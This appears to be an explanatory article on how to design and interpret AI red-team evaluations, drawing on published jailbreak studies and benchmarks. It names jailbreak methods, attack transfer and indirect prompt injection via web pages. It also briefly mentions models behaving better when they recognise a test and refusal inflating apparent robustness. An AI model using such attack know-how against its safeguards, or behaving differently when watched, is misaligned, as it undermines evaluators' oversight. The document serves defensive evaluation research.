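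In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) estimates that a reproduced harmful reply multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by about 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the team's procedure would produce a false finding. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. But ε has to cover the whole search, including every mistake the judge could have made, so the claim depends mainly on the human check at the end.

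The same success is weak evidence about how often the system fails. In Kaur's example, one harmful reply in 520 prompts raises the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by a factor of only about 1.5.

### This system fails at most so often

Once a developer releases a system, attackers can send it requests, read the replies and change their approach. A criminal who wants to defraud one company's customers doesn't care whether the attack works on anyone else's model. A red team that drops an attack because it works only on model A ignores a real weakness in that model.

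Fixed attacks tend to understate a system's risk. People developed them on other systems, so they include few of the attacks that work only on this one, and its developer may have trained it on them. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had mostly found attack success rates near zero.

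*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar gap on recent models. Attacks that disguise their wording succeeded in at most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts, and searches that adapted to the model's replies did far better. Adaptation may not explain the whole gap, because the kind of attack changed too. On a later point release, single persuasive messages succeeded 7.63% of the time, within a percentage point of a full tree search, so adapting to the replies added little there.

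The same study shows that such a rate can quickly go out of date. The attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the point release. A team therefore has to repeat the test after each update, even a minor one.

The search effort stated in a claim matters as much as the model version. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares two search budgets on a document-retrieval model before and after training against attacks. The training looked very effective when the search could examine up to about 8,000 candidates, but the improvement was much smaller with up to about 131,000.

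A team making this claim should first decide what access, skill and budget its attacker has. It should then run several complete campaigns with that budget, each from scratch, and count how many succeed. If none of ten campaigns succeeds, the chance of success per campaign could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 campaigns with no successes, which a program may be able to run but human experts rarely can.

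For a claim about one system, the team can tune attacks on the target throughout, but it needs new attempts to measure the winning attack's published success rate. The attempts used to pick the winner are likely to overstate that rate, because an attack can win partly by luck (the winner's curse). The team should also test the attacks on behaviours it didn't use to design its attack program, unless real attackers would have the same few behaviours in mind.

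Some attackers can't tune on the target. For example, someone who hides instructions in a web page may never see how the agent responds. To imitate that attacker, a team can tune its attacks on a substitute model and try them unchanged on the real system. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that attacks optimised this way can transfer, which lowers the attacker's costs. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks tuned on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.1% of cases on one set of requests and 25.5% on another. The attacks transferred better to several open models. The difference could come from the commercial models' training or size, or from filters around them.

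### How much a failed search proves

Suppose a red team attacks a new model and gets nowhere. The failure is reassuring only if the same team would probably have succeeded on an unsafe model. Kaur measures this with two rates. One, q₁, is the chance that the team's procedure succeeds on an unsafe model, and the other, q₀, is the chance that it succeeds on a model with an acceptable level of risk. The evidence from one failed campaign is then:

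evidence in bits = log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit of evidence halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a campaign fails 10% of the time on unsafe models and 90% of the time on safe ones. Failure is nine times as likely on a safe model, so a failed campaign provides log₂ 9, or 3.17, bits of evidence. After that failure, a team that began with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%.

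| Procedure | Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Failures observed | Evidence | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits | 1.3 |
| Campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| Campaign | 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, its failures don't help distinguish one kind of model from the other. A team that expects to report null results should therefore choose the procedure with the largest gap between its success rates on safe and unsafe models, even if another procedure succeeds more often.

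Attacks that discriminate well can greatly reduce the testing needed. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs evidence that divides the odds by 100, and three failed campaigns of the 90-and-10 kind would be enough. With fixed prompts, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a single harmful reply to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, and about 92,000 to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from half that rate.

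Kaur is the paper's only author and works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, but readers can check the algebra in a few lines. The rates are a bigger problem, because those in the table are illustrative and developers almost never publish the real ones. To estimate q₁, a team needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness. If the team's campaigns succeed on that model 18 times out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as 68%. With q₀ at 10%, each failed campaign would then provide only about 1.5 bits of evidence.

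The reference model also has to stay out of the search. If the team developed its attacks on that model, their fit to it will inflate q₁, and their failure on the new model will seem more reassuring than it should. A similar error occurs if the new model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the procedure will work less well on it than on the reference model.

The rate on acceptable models, q₀, is harder to estimate because someone must first decide which models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when its true value is unknown, which can only understate the evidence.

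Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed, without using the first campaign's results.

### Model A is more robust than model B

To compare models A and B fairly, a team can either select attacks on other models and run the same set on both, or tune attacks separately on each with equal effort. The shared set measures how well the models resist transferred attacks. Separate tuning measures how well they resist an attacker who has studied them, which is usually more important. Tuning attacks on A and then running the winners on both models is unfair to A, as earlier sections showed with benchmarks of past winners.

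For the common set, the team also has to leave out close relatives of A and B, because relatives often share weaknesses. For separate tuning, each search can use its own model, but the team should score both on new behaviours. If the two designs give different results, the team should report both, since a model may resist familiar attacks well but fail against an attacker who adapts.

Equal effort is hard to define. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that two attacks with the same number of queries can differ in compute by orders of magnitude. In its tests on ten models, larger models were harder to break with gradient-based attacks, but size made little difference to template-based attacks, which need little compute. A team comparing a small and a large model could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which kind of attack its budget favours.

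*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of research, therefore records how many times a model runs, how long it takes, and how many computing operations it uses for each attack. It also measures the development of an attack separately from the sampling of replies to it. Someone who reuses a published attack only has to do the sampling.

Giving every method the same budget can also be unfair, because some need many steps before they work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps the settings from each method's original paper and reports tokens per query alongside the attack success rate. There, PAIR succeeded often but used far more tokens than some methods with competitive success rates. A team comparing two models can avoid part of this problem by running the same methods with the same budget on both and repeating the comparison at several budgets.

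Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, adopted explicit fairness rules for a study of 19 attack methods and 15 defences. They wanted to find good combinations of defences, so some rules concern the defences:

1. Every attacker has the same capabilities. Attackers control only the user's message, see only the reply and get one message per attempt.
2. All attacks of the same kind get the same number of queries for each behaviour. The budgets range from 5 to 80, and an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each.
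3. Defences go through to the next stage according to how well the protected model still answers ordinary requests, by rank within comparable groups. Luo and Han found a fixed cut-off hard to justify because their measure of answer quality is relative.
4. Attacks keep the same budgets when they face a defence, so a defence can't look good merely because the attacker had fewer tries.
5. Final recommendations weigh security, the quality of ordinary answers, and the cost in memory and time.

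The rules about ordinary answers also matter when comparing models, because a model that refuses often can look robust. The red-team study of Fable 5 attributes much of that model's apparent advantage to its declining to engage.

Luo and Han also sent each request without any attack, using the same budget as the attacks. On Vicuna, an old open model, plain requests succeeded for 98% of behaviours with 80 tries. The four attack methods with that budget all did worse, succeeding for 70% to 91%. On GPT-4o, plain requests succeeded for 11% and the best attack for 87%. The attack rates alone would not have shown that the attacks clearly help on GPT-4o but not on Vicuna.

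Comparing two models can also require more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's harm rate. About 300 prompts without a harmful reply can rule out a harm rate of 1%. But Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,700 independent prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the chance is 23%. Running the same prompts on both models can reduce the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

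### A weakness common to many models

Success on one more model isn't enough for this claim. The new model may be related to the source model, or the judge may make the same mistake on both. A fair test separates everything that the search could have fitted:

1. Define the claim and the group of models it covers. A claim about one prompt requires testing that exact prompt, while a claim about a strategy requires new prompts that use it.
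2. Sort the models into families and assign whole families to either the search or the final test. A model built from another belongs in the same family. Angell and colleagues' finding that strong attacks transfer more predictably between similar models is a good reason to hold out families rather than single models.
3. Divide the behaviours and starting prompts in the same way.
4. Choose a different judge for the final test, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.
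5. Give every model in the search the same budget, and try each candidate several times on each of them.
6. Select attacks with a rule chosen in advance, then stop changing them.
7. Run the frozen attacks on the held-out families with the same number of repeated attempts on each model. Send plain requests with the same budget, and rerun the attacks on the search models to measure the rerun rate.
8. Report the result for each family, even if a single average looks better.

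Once the team uses the results to improve its attacks, the test families are part of the search, and the next test needs new families.

### Selecting on several models

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to select attacks by their results on several models. They used existing attack programs to write prompts for 200 harmful requests, then tried the prompts on four small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. One selection rule ranked prompts by how many of the four models they broke and kept the top 500. On ten models not used in the selection, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool.

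The same attack programs produced both sets, so the gain came from selection alone. The held-out models included larger and newer models and ones from other families. In a wider test on 13 models, ten had a higher attack success rate than the average for the four models used in selection.

To test whether the prompts were overfitted to one model family, the researchers rebuilt the set without the Llama models in the selection. The success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rates on two other Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 points. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of serious bias, but nearly every prompt succeeded on these models, so a bias would have been hard to detect. A hardened version of Llama 3 is a better test because its success rate was only 7.0%. Removing the Llama models from the selection lowered that rate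 to 5.6%, a drop of a fifth.

Their test held out models but used the same 200 requests for selection and testing. It also relied on one judge for these attacks, so mistakes that the judge repeats across models could count as transfer. The results are good evidence that selecting on several models helps, but weaker evidence for the exact rates.

The most broadly successful prompts also separated models less well. With random prompts, 39 of the 45 pairs of models had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap; with the top-ranked prompts, only 32 did. When most prompts succeed on most models, the scores are close together. Similarly, in Kaur's calculation, a procedure that beats safe and unsafe models alike provides no evidence. A rule that took the best prompts for each request in turn had a lower success rate, 73.3%, but separated 38 pairs. It may be better to use one set of prompts to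 show that a weakness is common and another to rank models.

### Mean, minimum or number of families

A team that scores each attack on several models still has to combine the scores. The table shows several ways to do this, using Luo and Han's results on six models for the four methods in their study that use a language model to write attacks. Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 count as one family here because Vicuna derives from Llama 2. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are the second family, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is the third. A method breaks a family if it succeeds for at least 10% of behaviours on every model in it.

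| Method | Mean of six models | Mean of three families | Minimum | Families broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 76.2% | 63.6% | 12% | 3 |
| PAP | 51.5% | 40.6% | 3% | 2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 49.2% | 38.7% | 1% | 2 |
| TAP | 45.5% | 40.4% | 17% | 3 |
| Plain requests | 36.8% | 30.9% | 9% | 1 |

The mean over models favours methods that do well on whichever family has the most models. TAP is six points behind PAP when each model counts equally, but almost level when each family counts equally. Either mean can also hide a success rate near zero on a hard model if the rates on easy models are very high.

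Ranking by the minimum puts TAP first instead of last. This ranking suits a claim that no tested model is safe, but the score depends only on Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 behaviours, the gap between 17% and 12% could easily be due to chance. A team that selects on the minimum will also discard an attack that works on every family but one.

Counting the model families a method breaks is the closest measure of how common a weakness is, but the count depends on the success rate required to call a family broken. If a method had to succeed for at least half of the behaviours, ReNeLLM would break two families and the other three methods would break none. The team should choose this threshold before the search and can use the mean success rate over families to settle ties.

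### Source models that slip into the test

Even careful teams can test attacks on models that helped to produce them. In another part of Luo and Han's study, a method called DSN had the second-highest average success rate of five methods that optimise strings of text on open models. Two of its five strings came from Vicuna and three from Llama 2, and both models were among the six used for scoring. On those two models, DSN succeeded for 93% and 97% of behaviours. On the other four, it averaged about 35% and ranked fourth of the five methods. The study chose DSN as one of its five representative attacks, partly because of its results on the models that produced its strings.

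*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a stricter separation between development and testing. MLCommons chose the settings for each attack on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those prompts out of the final test. It also excluded any model used to build the attacks, and allowed at most one model per developer in each of two size classes. It kept only requests that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 models, so that no request was included because of one model's quirk.

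Qwen2.5-7B was still included in the test, under a slightly different name, although it had generated the prompts for one of the 11 attacks and was one of the three models used to choose settings. MLCommons found the overlap only after running the test. It calculates that leaving out the affected attack would lower Qwen's rate of unsafe replies under attack by at most (1 − R)/10, where R is the measured rate. If R were 40%, the rate would fall by at most 6 percentage points.

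That limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. MLCommons chose the settings for the other ten attacks partly by how well they worked on Qwen, so it acknowledges that those results may also be too high. For the next version, it plans to check every candidate against a recorded list of models that took part, matching by underlying model rather than service name.

### Near-copies and related models

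A set of 500 attacks may contain far fewer than 500 independent tests. In the second Gray Swan competition, single participants wrote whole groups of nearly identical attacks. If one of these works on a new model, the others probably will too. The usual correction divides the number of attacks by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average group size and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose 20 people each wrote 25 near-identical attacks. The 500 attacks would be equivalent to about 147 independent ones if ρ were 0.1, and to 20 if ρ were 1.

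Kaur treats this formula as an approximation and prefers methods that model the grouping directly. A simple alternative is to draw whole groups at random, with replacement, calculate the success rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval in which each author's near-copies count as one item.

Models need the same treatment. Suppose a team finds a weakness in all three of its held-out families. Even if it chose the families at random, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of all families have the weakness. Finding it in ten out of ten would raise that limit to 74%. Testing more models from the same three families would hardly help, and there may not be ten unrelated families to test.

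### What holding models out costs

The search can't use any model family reserved for the final test. If a team holds out three of six families, it has only three left for identifying broad attacks, and Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues found that selecting on more models produced more effective attack sets. The team could instead hold out one family at a time and repeat the whole search for each, but that would require six searches.

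Broad selection also gives weaker attacks on any one model. In the opening example, choosing prompts by their average across models excluded prompt 1, although it was the stronger attack on model A. A developer who tested model A with prompts chosen this way would underestimate the model's risk. A team making both kinds of claim therefore needs two searches, or at least two selections from the same results.

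### What a report should state

Readers can judge whether the selection suits the claim if the report gives:

- the exact claim, and the version, system prompt and safeguards of each model
- every model and judge that took part in the search, including models that only wrote attacks
- the number of attacks tried, the selection rule and the number kept
- the budget for the search and for the final test, in queries and computing cost
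- what counts as one trial, with the exact numbers of trials and successes
- the rerun rate on the source models, and the transfer rate for each held-out family
- the success rate of plain requests with the same budget
- the judge's error rates and the results of human checks
- the groups of near-copies and how the confidence intervals treat them
- for a failed search, the procedure's success rates on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one

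A team already has most of these details. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact number of harmful cases and the exact total. None of the documents reported how far the results depended on one another.

An exact count can still leave out important information. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, or about 1.2%. It had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't publish how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive replies rather than prompts, so the rate that matters to them is the share of replies that are harmful, which nobody outside the company can calculate.
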